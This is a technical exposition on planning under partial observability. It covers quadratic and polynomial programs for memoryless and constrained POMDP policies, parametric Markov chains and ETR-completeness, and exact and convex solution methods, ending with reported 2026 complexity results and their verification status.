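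Among states that share an observation, we only need to compare each state's action probabilities with those of one reference state, and we can leave out one action because the probabilities add up to 1. With S states, A actions and N different observations, this gives (S − N)(A − 1) quadratic equations (Müller and Montúfar, 2022, *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space*). A model with 20 states, two actions and five observations has 15 such equations.

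The shortcut relies on the assumption that every policy visits every state. If the process never visits the reference state, both sides of its equations are zero, so the policy can act differently across the other states in the group. Writing the equations for every pair of look-alike states avoids this.

### The robot with a broken sensor

Suppose the robot from the running example can no longer tell the dock from the corridor. It has two buttons. The cautious one makes it wait at the dock and drive slowly in the corridor, and the bold one makes it go at the dock and drive fast in the corridor. A memoryless robot presses the bold button with the same probability everywhere, so p = q. In terms of visits, this is

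x(dock, go) [ x(corridor, slow) + x(corridor, fast) ] = x(corridor, fast) [ x(dock, wait) + x(dock, go) ].

The product x(dock, go) x(corridor, fast) appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

x(dock, go) x(corridor, slow) = x(corridor, fast) x(dock, wait).

Setting q = p in the earlier formulas gives a reward of 2p(1 + 2p)/(2 + p) and a risk of 2p²/(2 + p). Both increase with p, so the best policy uses the whole risk budget of 1/3. That gives 6p² − p − 2 = 0, whose positive solution is p = 2/3. The reward is then 7/6, compared with 4/3 for the robot that can see.

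| | Working sensor | Broken sensor |
|---|---|---|
| x(dock, wait) | 0 | 1/2 |
| x(dock, go) | 4/3 | 1 |
| x(corridor, slow) | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| x(corridor, fast) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Reward | 4/3 | 7/6 |

Both robots drive fast equally often. The one with the broken sensor loses 1/6 because it can limit its fast drives only by pressing the cautious button more often, which also makes it wait at the dock. A small increase in the risk bound therefore helps it more, raising its reward at a rate of 37/14, or about 2.64, compared with 2 for the other robot.

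The feasible region is no longer convex. Averaging the visits for p = q = 0 (always wait) and p = q = 1 (always go and drive fast) gives x(dock, wait) = 1, x(dock, go) = 2/3 and x(corridor, fast) = 1/3. These are the visits of the earlier policy with p = 0.4 and q = 1, which the robot cannot carry out without knowing where it is. They violate the quadratic equation, because its left side is zero and its right side is 1/3.

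Now change the risk bound to 1/4. The equation becomes 8p² − p − 2 = 0, and the optimum is

p = (1 + √65)/16 ≈ 0.566,

with a reward of (7 + √65)/16, or about 0.94. Every number in the problem is a fraction, but the optimal policy is irrational. This cannot happen in a linear program that has an optimal corner, because a corner solves a system of linear equations and its coordinates are therefore fractions whenever the data are. A solver for the quadratic program can only return an approximation, which may break the budget. Rounding p up to 0.5664, for example, gives a risk of about 0.250007.

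### Noisy sensors and higher degrees

A sensor may also be unreliable, so that one state can produce several observations. Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, describe the feasible visits for this case too. They start with the action probabilities that the policy produces in each state,

τ(a | s) = Σ_o O(o | s) π(a | o).

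Because τ is linear in π, a finite list of linear equations and inequalities describes the τ that memoryless policies can produce. Replacing τ(a | s) with x(s, a)/y(s) and multiplying by the totals y(s) to clear the denominators then gives polynomial constraints on the visits.

Their smallest example has two states. The agent always receives observation 1 in state 1, but in state 2 it receives observation 1 or 2 with equal probability. Half the time in state 2, it must therefore act as it would in state 1. If it takes some action with probability 0.8 in state 1, it must take that action with probability at least 0.4 in state 2. In general, τ(a | 2) has to be at least half of τ(a | 1), which becomes

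2 x(2, a) y(1) ≥ x(1, a) y(2).

The degree of such a polynomial is the number of states whose action probabilities appear in the original linear condition. The degree is 2 here and in all the equations for look-alike states. A condition that involves five states has degree 5, and with four actions it can contain 1,280 terms. These polynomials depend only on the sensor, so changing the transition probabilities, the starting distribution or the discount factor affects only the linear constraints.

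A similar count applies if the action probabilities are the unknowns. The reward is then a ratio of two polynomials, whose degree in the probabilities for one observation is at most the number of states that can produce that observation. For example, the robot's reward with a working sensor is 2p(1 + 2q)/(2 + p), which has degree 1 in both p and q. With the broken sensor, both states produce the same observation, and the reward becomes 2p(1 + 2p)/(2 + p), which has degree 2 in p.

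The degree matters because a ratio of degree 1 always has a maximum at an end of its range, but one of higher degree can have several peaks. In the two-state example, the best policy earns 5/6, but always taking action 1 is a local optimum that earns only about 0.75. Müller and Montúfar ran a gradient method from 15 random starting points, and five of the runs ended at this worse policy.

### How much randomising a poor sensor requires

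In an ordinary MDP, only a budget can make randomising necessary, but an agent that cannot see the full state may need to randomise even without one. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) describes a maze of 13 cells in which an agent senses only the walls around it. Two of the cells look the same, but the agent must go east in one and west in the other. Any deterministic memoryless policy takes the same direction in both, so the agent loops without ever reaching the reward. If it chooses between east and west at random, it eventually reaches the reward.

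The amount of randomising needed is also limited. An observation is ambiguous if more than one state can produce it. With U ambiguous observations and A actions, some optimal memoryless policy uses at most U(A − 1) more actions, summed over observations, than a deterministic one. The maze has two ambiguous observations and four actions, so the bound is 6, whereas a policy that randomised over all four actions at every observation would use 30 more. Some problems need all U(A − 1) extra actions.

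The result does not cover budgets, but it is easy to extend to them if each state always produces the same observation. Fixing the action probabilities for the ambiguous observations at their optimal values leaves an ordinary CMDP, in which K budgets add at most K further actions.

### Memory as part of the state

Randomising is often a poor substitute for memory. Amato, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2007), in *Solving POMDPs Using Quadratically Constrained Linear Programs*, give an example with two states that look the same. Action 1 is right in state 1 and action 2 is right in state 2. The right action earns a reward and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong one costs the same amount and leaves it where it is. The agent starts in either state with equal probability. For a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the expected totals are:

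| Policy | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Always take the same action | −9 |
| Choose at random each time | 0 |
| Alternate between the two actions | 9 |

Alternating works because action 1 always leads to state 2, whichever state the agent was in before. To alternate, the agent only has to remember its last action.

A finite-state controller is a policy whose memory has a fixed number of states, called nodes. The current node determines the probability of each action, and the next node depends, possibly at random, on the action and the next observation. Such a controller is a memoryless policy for a larger model. In that model, each state pairs an original state with a node, the agent observes the node along with the original observation, and each action combines an original action with a choice of next node.

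One bit of memory makes up for the robot's broken sensor. The robot starts at the dock and its moves are deterministic, so it can use the bit to keep track of where it is and earn the full 4/3. But the program now has four states, two observations and four actions, which give 16 variables, four flow equations and six quadratic equations, compared with four variables and one quadratic equation before. The solver also has to determine what the bit represents.

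Amato and colleagues write the search for the best controller of a given size as a nonlinear program. Their unknowns are values, not visits. Let V(n, s) be the expected reward from state s when the controller is at node n, and let w(n′, a | n, o) be the probability of taking action a at node n and then moving to n′ if the next observation is o. The program maximises the value of the starting node, averaged over the starting distribution, subject to

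V(n, s) = Σ_a ψ(a | n) r(s, a) + γ Σ_{a, s′, o, n′} P(s′ | s, a) O(o | s′) w(n′, a | n, o) V(n′, s′)

for every node n and state s. Here ψ(a | n) is the sum of w(n′, a | n, o) over n′. It must be the same for every o, because the agent acts before the next observation arrives. Using one variable w for the action and the next node together keeps the products down to two unknowns.

One test of the program used Hallway, a navigation problem with 57 states, 21 observations and five actions. A controller with ten nodes has 10,500 probabilities w and 570 values. An ordinary nonlinear solver took about nine minutes to find a controller whose value was 40% higher than that of a 1,500-node controller, which an earlier method had taken 69 hours to compute.

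The comparison probably used two different versions of the problem. They gave 1.519 as the most reward a robot that sees the full state could earn. Reaching the goal gives a reward of only 1, so the robot must have been able to reach it repeatedly. A year later, *Optimizing Fixed-Size Stochastic Controllers for POMDPs* (Amato, Bernstein and Zilberstein, 2008) listed what appears to be the same 69-hour result for a version that stops at the goal. On that version, the nonlinear program's controller earned slightly less than the larger controller, 0.47 against 0.51.

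The 2008 paper also compares the program with methods that work on a sample of the agent's possible beliefs about its state. HSVI2 is one of the fastest of these. In the variant of the nonlinear program shown here, the solver chooses only the moves between nodes, and each node's action is fixed in advance:

| Problem | States | Nonlinear program: value | Nodes | Time | HSVI2: value | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
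| Tiger-grid | 36 | 2.20 | 32 | 1,823 s | 2.30 | 52 s |
| Hallway | 60 | 0.49 | 24 | 330 s | 0.52 | 2.4 s |
| Hallway2 | 93 | 0.29 | 18 | 240 s | 0.35 | 1.5 s |
| Tag | 870 | −10.48 | 5 | 2,117 s | −6.36 | 24 s |

The times were measured on different computers, but the differences are too large to come from the hardware. The program's advantage is that its controllers are small. The 24-node controller for Hallway fits on a very simple device and comes within 6% of HSVI2's value.

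For memoryless policies, a planner can use either values or visits as the unknowns. Müller and Montúfar compared the two programs, using the same solver, on random mazes in which the agent sees only the eight cells around it. Both gave similar rewards, but the running time grew much faster with maze size when the unknowns were values. In mazes with 49 states and discount factors of at least 0.9999, the solver failed to converge in about 15% of cases for the program with values, while the program with visits remained stable.

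None of these experiments includes a budget. A budget would be another reason to prefer the program with visits, because the program with values needs another set of bilinear equations for each cost.

### An exact integer program for finite horizons

A memoryless agent without budgets does not need to randomise if the process runs for a fixed number of steps and the policy can change from step to step. Each run passes through each step only once, so with all other action probabilities fixed, the expected reward is linear in the probabilities for one step and one observation. Some single action is therefore always at least as good as a mixture. This argument fails for a stationary policy because the same probabilities can apply more than once in a run.

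Cohen and Parmentier (2022), in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs*, use this fact to turn the nonlinear program into an exact mixed-integer program. Let m_t(s) be the probability of being in state s at step t, and m_t(s, o, a) the probability of being there, observing o and taking action a. The only nonlinear constraint is

m_t(s, o, a) = π_t(a | o) O(o | s) m_t(s).

Since π_t(a | o) can be restricted to 0 or 1, three linear inequalities can replace the product:

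m_t(s, o, a) ≤ O(o | s) m_t(s),

m_t(s, o, a) ≤ π_t(a | o),

m_t(s, o, a) ≥ O(o | s) m_t(s) + π_t(a | o) − 1.

If π_t(a | o) is 0, the second inequality forces m_t(s, o, a) to be 0. If π_t(a | o) is 1, the first and third inequalities force m_t(s, o, a) to equal O(o | s) m_t(s).

When π_t(a | o) is a fraction, the inequalities allow the agent to act differently in states that produce the same observation. Cohen and Parmentier prove that the relaxation without whole-number requirements has the same optimal value as the MDP in which the agent sees the full state, so it gives a solver a weak upper bound to start from. They tighten the relaxation with extra linear constraints, which require the action to be independent of the current state, given the previous state, the previous action and the current observation.

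With a horizon of 20 steps and a one-hour time limit, the solver found a provably optimal memoryless policy for 24 of 28 benchmark problems. It was usually faster than a global solver working on the nonlinear version. On a grid problem with 11 states, it took 137 seconds, while the global solver took 564.

In 20 of the 28 problems, the memoryless policy came within 20% of an upper bound on what any policy could earn, even one with unlimited memory. The worst case was a well-known problem in which an agent must open one of two doors, knowing that a tiger is behind one of them. It can listen first, but each sound is only a weak hint. An agent without memory cannot combine the hints, and it loses more than it gains.

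With a budget added, this program would find only the best deterministic policy, which may earn less than a randomised one.

### Improving one step at a time

In December 2025, van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, published a much faster method that gives up the guarantee of a global optimum. It also finds deterministic policies for a fixed number of steps. For the current policy, it stores the probability of each state at each step and the value of each action in each state from that step onwards. It then improves the policy at one step:

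1. For each observation, work out how likely each hidden state is.
2. Average the action values over those states.
3. Choose the action with the highest average.

Ordinary policy iteration can improve all steps at once. When the policy cannot see the full state, this could make it worse, because a new action at one step changes which states are likely to lie behind each later observation. The method therefore changes one step at a time and updates its figures before moving to the next. Sweeping forwards and then backwards through the steps needs only one update per improvement, about half the work of always sweeping in one direction.

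The expected reward never falls, but the method stops when no change at a single step would increase it, which can be well short of the best policy. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons twice and can't see or remember the first press. Pressing A twice earns 1, pressing B twice earns 2, and pressing one of each earns 0. If the method starts from pressing A twice, changing either press alone reduces the reward to 0, so it stops at 1.

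In a random problem with 200 states, 50 observations, 50 actions and 20 steps, the method took 0.7 seconds, and a gradient method took 516 seconds to reach the same local optimum. The faster method took 15 seconds with 500 states, 100 observations, 100 actions and 50 steps. Van Zuijlen and Antunes found Cohen and Parmentier's integer program too slow for more than three observations and actions, even with 20 states and five steps. In one of these tests, the integer program returned a value of 3.128, while exhaustive search found 3.214. The integer program is an exact method, but Cohen and Parmentier's model makes the agent take its first action before it observes anything, which may explain the shortfall.

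Parmentier, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Integer programming on the junction tree polytope for influence diagrams*, study graphs of chance events, decisions and rewards, which include finite-horizon MDPs and POMDPs. They prove that improving one decision at a time is guaranteed to reach the best policy in exactly the graphs where, for a suitable choice of variables, the probabilities that policies can produce form a convex set. In these graphs, a linear program solves the problem. Finite-horizon MDPs belong to this class, but memoryless POMDPs in general do not.

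### Unlimited memory

An agent that remembers everything can summarise its history as a belief, which is a probability b(s) for each state. After it takes action a and observes o, the new belief in state s′ is proportional to

O(o | s′) Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the observation. The agent therefore faces an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs, and it knows its current belief. The reward, the flow constraints and the budgets are again linear when the unknowns are the discounted visits to each belief-action pair. The program needs no equations linking states that look alike, because an agent with the same belief has no reason to act differently.

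For the robot with the broken sensor, this program reduces to the original one with four variables. The robot starts at a known place, the dock, so its belief is always either "certainly the dock" or "certainly the corridor". Even if it started at an unknown place, one press of the cautious button would make its location certain, because the robot is always at the dock afterwards.

In most POMDPs, however, the number of beliefs keeps growing. With two actions and two observations, there can be 4²⁰ histories after 20 steps, or about 10¹², and each may lead to its own belief. Over an infinite horizon, the problem is undecidable even with discounting, meaning that no algorithm can determine in every case whether some policy earns more than a given amount. Discounting does make approximation possible, because rewards beyond a distant enough step add little to the total, but the computation can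 grow exponentially with the number of steps included.

Planning is harder still for several agents that see different things, because they do not share a belief. For a fixed number of steps, *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* describes each agent's policy by its possible sequences of actions and observations, which is far more compact than listing whole decision trees. An integer program then finds an optimal joint policy.

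For a single agent, Cohen and Parmentier combine beliefs with their program for memoryless policies. At each step, the agent updates its belief and solves the program for the next two to five steps, planning as if it will have no memory during them. It takes the first action, keeps its memory, and repeats the process. On most benchmarks, this method did at least as well as SARSOP, a leading belief-based solver, and each decision took at most about half a second.

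## How hard are the nonlinear systems to solve exactly?

The best policy for a robot with a broken sensor can have irrational probabilities, so it can't always be written exactly as fractions. An exact method can still answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether some memoryless policy earns at least 0.9 within the budget. In general, these questions are as hard as deciding whether arbitrary polynomial equations have a solution in real numbers.

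### The existential theory of the reals

The existential theory of the reals (ETR) is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients, joined by "and", "or" and "not", has a real solution. ETR, also written ∃ℝ, is also the class of problems that can be translated into this one in polynomial time. A problem in the class is ETR-complete if every other problem in the class can be translated into it in the same way. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, trace the class to two traditions, one in computing on real numbers and the other in geometry. One geometric example is the art gallery problem, which asks whether a given number of guards can watch every point of a building.

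Every problem in NP belongs to ETR, because the equation x(1 − x) = 0 can encode each yes-or-no choice. The converse is doubtful because a real solution may have no short description. For example, the system x₁ = 2, x₂ = x₁², x₃ = x₂² and so on gives x₄₁ the value 2 to the power 2⁴⁰, which has about a trillion binary digits and is too long to write out as a short proof that the system has a solution. John Canny showed in 1988 that ETR lies in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

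### Markov chains with unknown probabilities

In a parametric MDP (pMDP), the transition probabilities are polynomials in unknown parameters, and fixing the parameters gives an ordinary MDP. If every state has only one action, the model is a parametric Markov chain. Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate this with Knuth and Yao's method of simulating a die by flipping coins. Their version alternates between two coins, which land heads with probabilities x and y. The probability of rolling a two is then

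x(1 − x)(1 − y) / (1 − xy).

Fair coins give 1/6, while x = 2/5 and y = 7/10 give only 1/10. Suppose a specification requires more than 3/20, and we know only that x and y lie between 2/5 and 3/5. The specification can fail, because x = 2/5 and y = 3/5 give 12/95, or about 0.126.

The same parameter can appear in many transitions and must have the same value in all of them. If each transition had its own interval of possible probabilities, the same coin could have different biases at different points in the process, and the analysis would be too pessimistic.

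To write reachability as a polynomial system, let v(s) be the probability of reaching a target from state s. Then

v(s) = 1 if s is a target,

v(s) = 0 if no target can be reached from s,

v(s) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s) v(s′) otherwise.

The third line multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown values, as the policy-evaluation equations do when the policy is unknown. Adding a threshold such as v(start) ≥ 1/2 completes the system. The second line is necessary because, without it, a state that only loops back to itself would satisfy v = v for any number. Setting a parameter to 0 or 1 can remove a transition and make a target unreachable from some states, so the states that need this line depend on the parameters. Software tools usually avoid this problem by keeping all parameters strictly between 0 and 1.

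A pMDP also has a policy, so a planner may look for parameter values at which some policy meets the threshold, or values at which every policy does, as if an adversary picked the actions. If every policy must keep the probability at or below 1/2, the third line becomes v(s) ≥ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every action a. These are the inequalities of the linear program for values, except that the probabilities are unknown.

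### Turning a polynomial into a Markov chain

Reachability can be written as a polynomial system, so these problems all lie in ETR. Proving completeness also requires translating any polynomial system into a parametric Markov chain. Adding variables first reduces the system to quadratic equations. The sum of their squares is a single polynomial of degree four that is never negative and is zero exactly at the solutions. After rescaling, only solutions between 0 and 1 need to be considered, so each variable can serve as a transition probability.

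Take the equation 2x² = 1. It has a solution exactly when some x satisfies

(2x² − 1)² = 4x⁴ − 4x² + 1 ≤ 0.

A Markov chain can produce x⁴ by requiring four heads in a row, but it cannot produce a negative term. We therefore replace −x² by x(1 − x) + (1 − x) − 1, which is the same polynomial. Moving the constants to the right and dividing by 12 gives

⅓ x⁴ + ⅓ x(1 − x) + ⅓ (1 − x) ≤ ¼.

The left side is the probability of reaching the target in a small chain that starts by taking one of three branches with equal probability. The first branch reaches the target after four heads, the second after a head and then a tail, and the third after a single tail. Any other result leads to a dead end. The probability of reaching the target is exactly 1/4 when x = 1/√2 and larger for every other x between 0 and 1, so it can be at most 1/4 exactly when the equation has a solution.

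The same trick works for longer terms. For example, −xyz equals (1 − x)yz + (1 − y)z + (1 − z) − 1. A negative term of degree d becomes at most d positive terms plus a constant, so the chain stays small. Swapping the target and the dead ends turns an "at most" bound into an "at least" bound.

Strict comparisons are different. A sum of squares can reach zero but never fall below it, so the construction cannot be used to ask for a probability strictly below 1/4. An adversary gets around this. Several strict inequalities together are also ETR-complete, and an adversary's first action can choose which one to test, so the planner must satisfy them all. Winkler, Junges and colleagues (2019), in *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, list the results for models in which every unknown probability is x or 1 − x for some parameter x:

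| Question | Fixed number of parameters | Any number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, threshold ≤ or ≥ | Polynomial time | ETR-complete |
| Chain, threshold < or > | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| MDP, some policy, ≤ or ≥ | In NP | ETR-complete |
| MDP, some policy, < or > | In NP | NP-hard |
| MDP, every policy, any comparison | In NP | ETR-complete |

Keeping the parameters strictly between 0 and 1 does not change the classes in this table.

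### When there are few parameters

For a chain with a fixed number of parameters, a polynomial-time algorithm can write the probability of reaching the target as a ratio of two polynomials, as for the die. It then has to decide whether a system with a fixed number of variables has a solution, which also takes polynomial time.

If the planner can also choose the policy, a deterministic policy is a short proof of a "yes" answer, since we can fix that policy and check the chain that remains. If the threshold must hold for every policy, the proof is an adversary's policy that is optimal for some suitable parameter values, and we can verify it with local inequalities like those above. Neither proof includes the parameter values, which may be irrational.

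The running time is polynomial in the number of states when the number of parameters is fixed, but it grows exponentially with the number of parameters. In a chain with 20 states, the two polynomials can have degree 20. A polynomial of that degree has up to 231 terms in two parameters, 53,130 in five and about 30 million in ten.

Deciding whether a probability is exactly 0 or 1 is easier, because the answer depends on which transitions exist. Trying the values 0, 1/2 and 1 for each parameter is enough. Junges and colleagues show that these questions can be answered in polynomial time if the parameters must stay strictly between 0 and 1. If the parameters may equal 0 or 1, deciding whether some values make the probability exactly 1 is NP-complete. Deciding whether the probability can be positive remains easy, since setting every parameter to 1/2 keeps every transition.

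### Memoryless policies as parameters

A memoryless policy must use the same action probabilities in all states that produce the same observation. Treating these probabilities as parameters turns the POMDP into a parametric Markov chain. For the robot with the broken sensor, the only parameter is p, the probability of pressing the bold button. When there are three or more actions, a sequence of coin flips can select one.

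The translation also works in reverse. Each parameter becomes an observation, and the two sides of its coin become two actions. The three-branch chain, for example, describes an agent with no sensor and two buttons. If the target is a failure, the agent's safest memoryless policy is to press the first button with probability 1/√2. Deciding whether a memoryless policy can keep a failure probability at or below a threshold is therefore ETR-complete. Junges and colleagues note that the equivalence extends to controllers with any fixed amount of memory.

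In 2012, Nikos Vlassis, Michael Littman and David Barber proved that it is NP-hard to find the best stationary randomised policy for an agent with no sensor in a discounted MDP. The yes-or-no version of the problem is in PSPACE and is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, which asks whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers is at most a given whole number.

The best total reward can contain a square root when an optimal probability solves a quadratic equation. With a risk limit of 1/4, for example, the robot with the broken sensor earns (7 + √65)/16. For a fleet of such robots, each with its own numbers and budget, the best total reward can be a sum of many different square roots. Comparing that sum with a threshold may require many digits, since even √10 + √11 and √5 + √18 differ by less than 0.0002. In 2012, nobody knew whether a polynomial number of digits always suffices,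 or whether the problem of comparing such sums is in NP. A proof that the policy problem is in NP would also have shown that this comparison problem is in NP, so Vlassis and colleagues had good reason not to expect an easy proof.

### Nested probabilities and safe distributions

PCTL* is a temporal logic whose formulas can place one probability requirement inside another, as in "the robot is always in a state from which the chance of driving fast within two steps is at most 1/2". The earlier linear programs handled requirements that apply once, from the start. Here the inner requirement must hold in every state the robot reaches, so it applies to how the policy continues from there.

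For a stationary policy, the requirement becomes a polynomial system whose unknowns are the action probabilities and, for each state, the probability that the inner event happens. The system also joins cases with "or", depending on which transitions the policy uses and which states satisfy each inner requirement. For the robot with a working sensor, the chance of a fast drive within two steps is q from the corridor and pq from the dock. So if the robot ever enters the corridor, the requirement is q ≤ 1/2.

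For a fixed formula, this system grows polynomially with the MDP, so the problem is in PSPACE. Long formulas need large automata, which can make the system much bigger. This result depends on restricting policies to be stationary or to use a fixed amount of memory. Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues proved in 2006 that with unlimited memory, the problem is undecidable even for PCTL, a fragment of PCTL*.

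Another requirement limits the distribution over states at every step, such as allowing at most half of a large fleet of robots in the corridor. A finite-horizon linear program can include one limit per step, but an infinite horizon would need infinitely many. In 2023, S. Akshay and colleagues proposed searching for an invariant, a polyhedron that contains the starting distribution and only distributions that meet the limit. Under the policy, a distribution that starts in the polyhedron never leaves it.

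Let m be the share of the fleet in the corridor. All of those robots return to the dock, and a share p of the others set out, so the next value of m is p(1 − m). We look for a number c ≤ 1/2 such that 0 ≤ m ≤ c always implies p − pm ≤ c. Farkas' lemma turns this statement about every m into a search for a few multipliers. It says that a linear inequality follows from other linear inequalities that have a common solution exactly when some nonnegative combination of them gives it or a stronger one. Multiplying m ≤ c by y₁ and −m ≤ 0 by y₂ gives the conditions

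y₁ − y₂ = −p, y₁ c ≤ c − p, y₁ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ 0.

The unknowns c and y₁ are multiplied, so the system is again polynomial, and solving it takes polynomial memory. One solution is c = p = 1/2, with y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 1/2. No stationary policy can use a larger p, because all robots start at the dock.

This policy is safe, but it keeps only a third of the fleet in the corridor in the long run, so it is not the best choice if the operator wants as many robots as possible at work. A policy that sends half the robots at step 0, and then sends every robot at the dock at each later step, keeps exactly half the fleet in the corridor. Akshay and colleagues therefore also give an algorithm for non-stationary policies. Either algorithm can miss a safe policy if its invariant needs more inequalities than the planner allowed.

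### How exact solvers work

George Collins introduced cylindrical algebraic decomposition in 1975. It divides the space of unknowns into finitely many cells in which no polynomial changes sign, then tests one point in each. Suppose we ask whether the robot with a working sensor can earn at least 5/4 within its risk budget of 1/3. In terms of action probabilities, the conditions are

6pq ≤ p + 2 and 2p(1 + 2q) ≥ 5(p + 2)/4,

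with p and q between 0 and 1. (The linear program answers this more easily, but the example has only two unknowns.) The method proceeds as follows:

1. Eliminate q by finding every p at which the two boundary curves cross or one of them meets an edge of the square. These values are 2/5, 10/19 and 14/17.
2. Together with the ends 0 and 1, they give five points and four intervals. Pick one p from each.
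3. For each chosen p, solve the remaining conditions on q. At p = 9/10, any q between about 0.507 and 0.537 works, so the answer is yes.

With more unknowns, the method eliminates them one after another. Each elimination compares pairs of polynomials, so the number of polynomials can roughly square while their degrees also grow. The worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of unknowns. If we start with two polynomials and the number squares at each of nine eliminations, we end up with 2⁵¹². Implementations often struggle with more than about five or six unknowns. Other algorithms need only singly exponential time in theory, but they have large constants and have seen little practical use.

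Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers try to avoid building all the cells by combining a logical search with reasoning about numbers. The solver Z3 includes an algorithm of this kind by Dejan Jovanović and Leonardo de Moura. The algorithm assigns values to the unknowns one at a time. If it first tries p = 1/2, the reward condition requires q ≥ 17/16, which is impossible. It then derives from the polynomials involved in this conflict that every p below 10/19 fails for the same reason. It might next try p = 3/5, where the reward condition requires q ≥ 0.854 but the budget requires q ≤ 0.722. This second conflict rules out every p up to 14/17. A third guess, p = 9/10, succeeds.

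The saving depends on whether some policy reaches the threshold. Showing that none does means ruling out every possible assignment, and proving a policy optimal requires showing that no policy achieves any higher reward. For a POMDP with 20 states, two actions, five observations and one budget, a memoryless policy has five unknown probabilities, and the system also includes 20 unknown values for the reward and 20 for the risk. Eliminating the values leaves only the five probabilities but produces polynomials with many terms. Exact solvers are therefore most useful for small models or for checking a solution found another way, while larger pMDPs usually need approximations, such as convex ones.

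### The complexity results of October 2026

Until autumn 2026, the best general upper bound on ETR was PSPACE. The new bound uses the counting hierarchy, which lies between NP and PSPACE. Its first level, PP, covers problems where the task is to decide whether more than half of all possible guesses pass a quick test. Each later level allows the same kind of counting, but with instant answers to problems from the level below.

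In February, Andrews, Garg and Schost (2026) showed in *Hilbert's Nullstellensatz is in the Counting Hierarchy* that deciding whether polynomial equations have a complex solution is in the counting hierarchy. Real solutions are harder because the method must also handle inequalities and separate real roots from complex ones. In June, *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* (2026) still listed the real case as open.

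On 6 October, OpenAI published a proof listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) as "Existential–universal real sentences in the counting hierarchy". An existential–universal real sentence says that there are real numbers x for which a polynomial condition holds for all real numbers y. ETR is the special case without y. According to Meiburg's *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (2026), the proof covers any fixed number of alternations between "there exist" and "for all", and places ETR at level 26 of the counting hierarchy.

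Meiburg's own manuscript from a week earlier, which ChatGPT wrote almost entirely, places ETR at level 4 and square-root sums at level 2. It gives level 9w + 17 for sentences with w blocks of quantifiers, so existential–universal sentences are at level 35. A group of researchers is working through the manuscript's proof, and the most essential arguments appear correct to them. According to OpenAI's collection, its papers are at different stages of checking. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count complete Lean certificates for 42% of the 372 problems in the release, three withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones.

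The ETR-complete problems for parametric MDPs and memoryless policies therefore also lie at level 4. They cannot be PSPACE-complete unless PSPACE collapses to that level, which would be very surprising. The existential–universal result also covers questions such as whether some memoryless policy stays within its budget for every coin bias in a given range. These results help a planner little, because even the first level requires comparing counts over exponentially many guesses, which nobody knows how to do quickly in general.

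On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The hypothesis says that deciding whether a logical formula with n variables and three literals per clause can be true takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. The manuscript and a Lean formalisation are public, but *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported the next day that independent examination was still under way. According to OpenAI, the new algorithm takes fewer steps than any such bound for large enough n. Such an algorithm would not have to be polynomial. For example, one that takes 2^√n steps would violate the hypothesis but still need 2¹⁰⁰ steps for n = 10,000.

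If the refutation of ETH holds, it undermines only the lower bounds that assume ETH or a stronger version of it. Finding the best stationary deterministic policy for a CMDP and finding the best memoryless policy for a POMDP both remain NP-hard, because NP-hardness rests on translations between problems and does not depend on ETH. The refutation also gives no faster algorithm for ETR, because logical formulas translate into polynomial systems but no efficient translation in the other direction is known.

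The claimed refutation has no effect on practical solvers either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

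## How are the nonlinear programs solved in practice?

Planners usually solve the larger nonlinear programs with local methods, which start from a guess and improve it by solving a series of easier convex problems. Each convex problem approximates the original program accurately only near the current solution.

A local method can fail to find a policy that meets the requirements even when one exists. In Müller and Montúfar's two-state example, the best policy meets a required reward of 0.8, but a local search can stop at a poorer local optimum that does not. Finding a policy that meets the requirements is ETR-complete in general, but a model checker can quickly confirm whether a given policy does by computing its reward and risk.

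The robot with the broken sensor is small enough to compare the methods by hand. It presses the bold button with probability p wherever it is, its risk limit is 1/3, and its best policy is p = 2/3. If u is its discounted risk from the dock, the risk equations reduce to

u = p² − ½pu.

The reward increases with p, so we want the largest p for which u is at most 1/3. The term p² is convex, so only the product pu makes the problem nonconvex.

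### Geometric programming

Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Convex Programming for the Efficient Verification of Parametric MDPs*, took logarithms to turn the products into sums. A constraint that a sum of products with positive coefficients is at most 1 becomes convex when written in terms of the variables' logarithms. A program with such constraints is called a geometric program.

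For the robot, let p̄ be the probability of the cautious button and w the risk from the corridor. The equation for the dock, relaxed to an inequality, is u ≥ ½p̄u + ½pw. Dividing by u gives

½p̄ + ½pw/u ≤ 1,

which has the required form. The relaxation is safe because u can now only overstate the risk.

The equation p + p̄ = 1 does not have the required form, so the program uses the constraint p + p̄ ≤ 1 instead and minimises 1/p + 1/p̄, which pushes both probabilities up. For the robot, this gives p = p̄ = 1/2, a feasible policy that is far from the best, with a risk of 0.2 and a reward of 0.8.

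Probabilities that fail to add up to 1 do not prove that the original problem has no solution, although Cubuktepe and colleagues state that they do. For the robot with a risk limit of 0.05, the minimum is at about p = 0.24 and p̄ = 0.73, which add up to less than 1, yet p = 0.2 would satisfy the limit.

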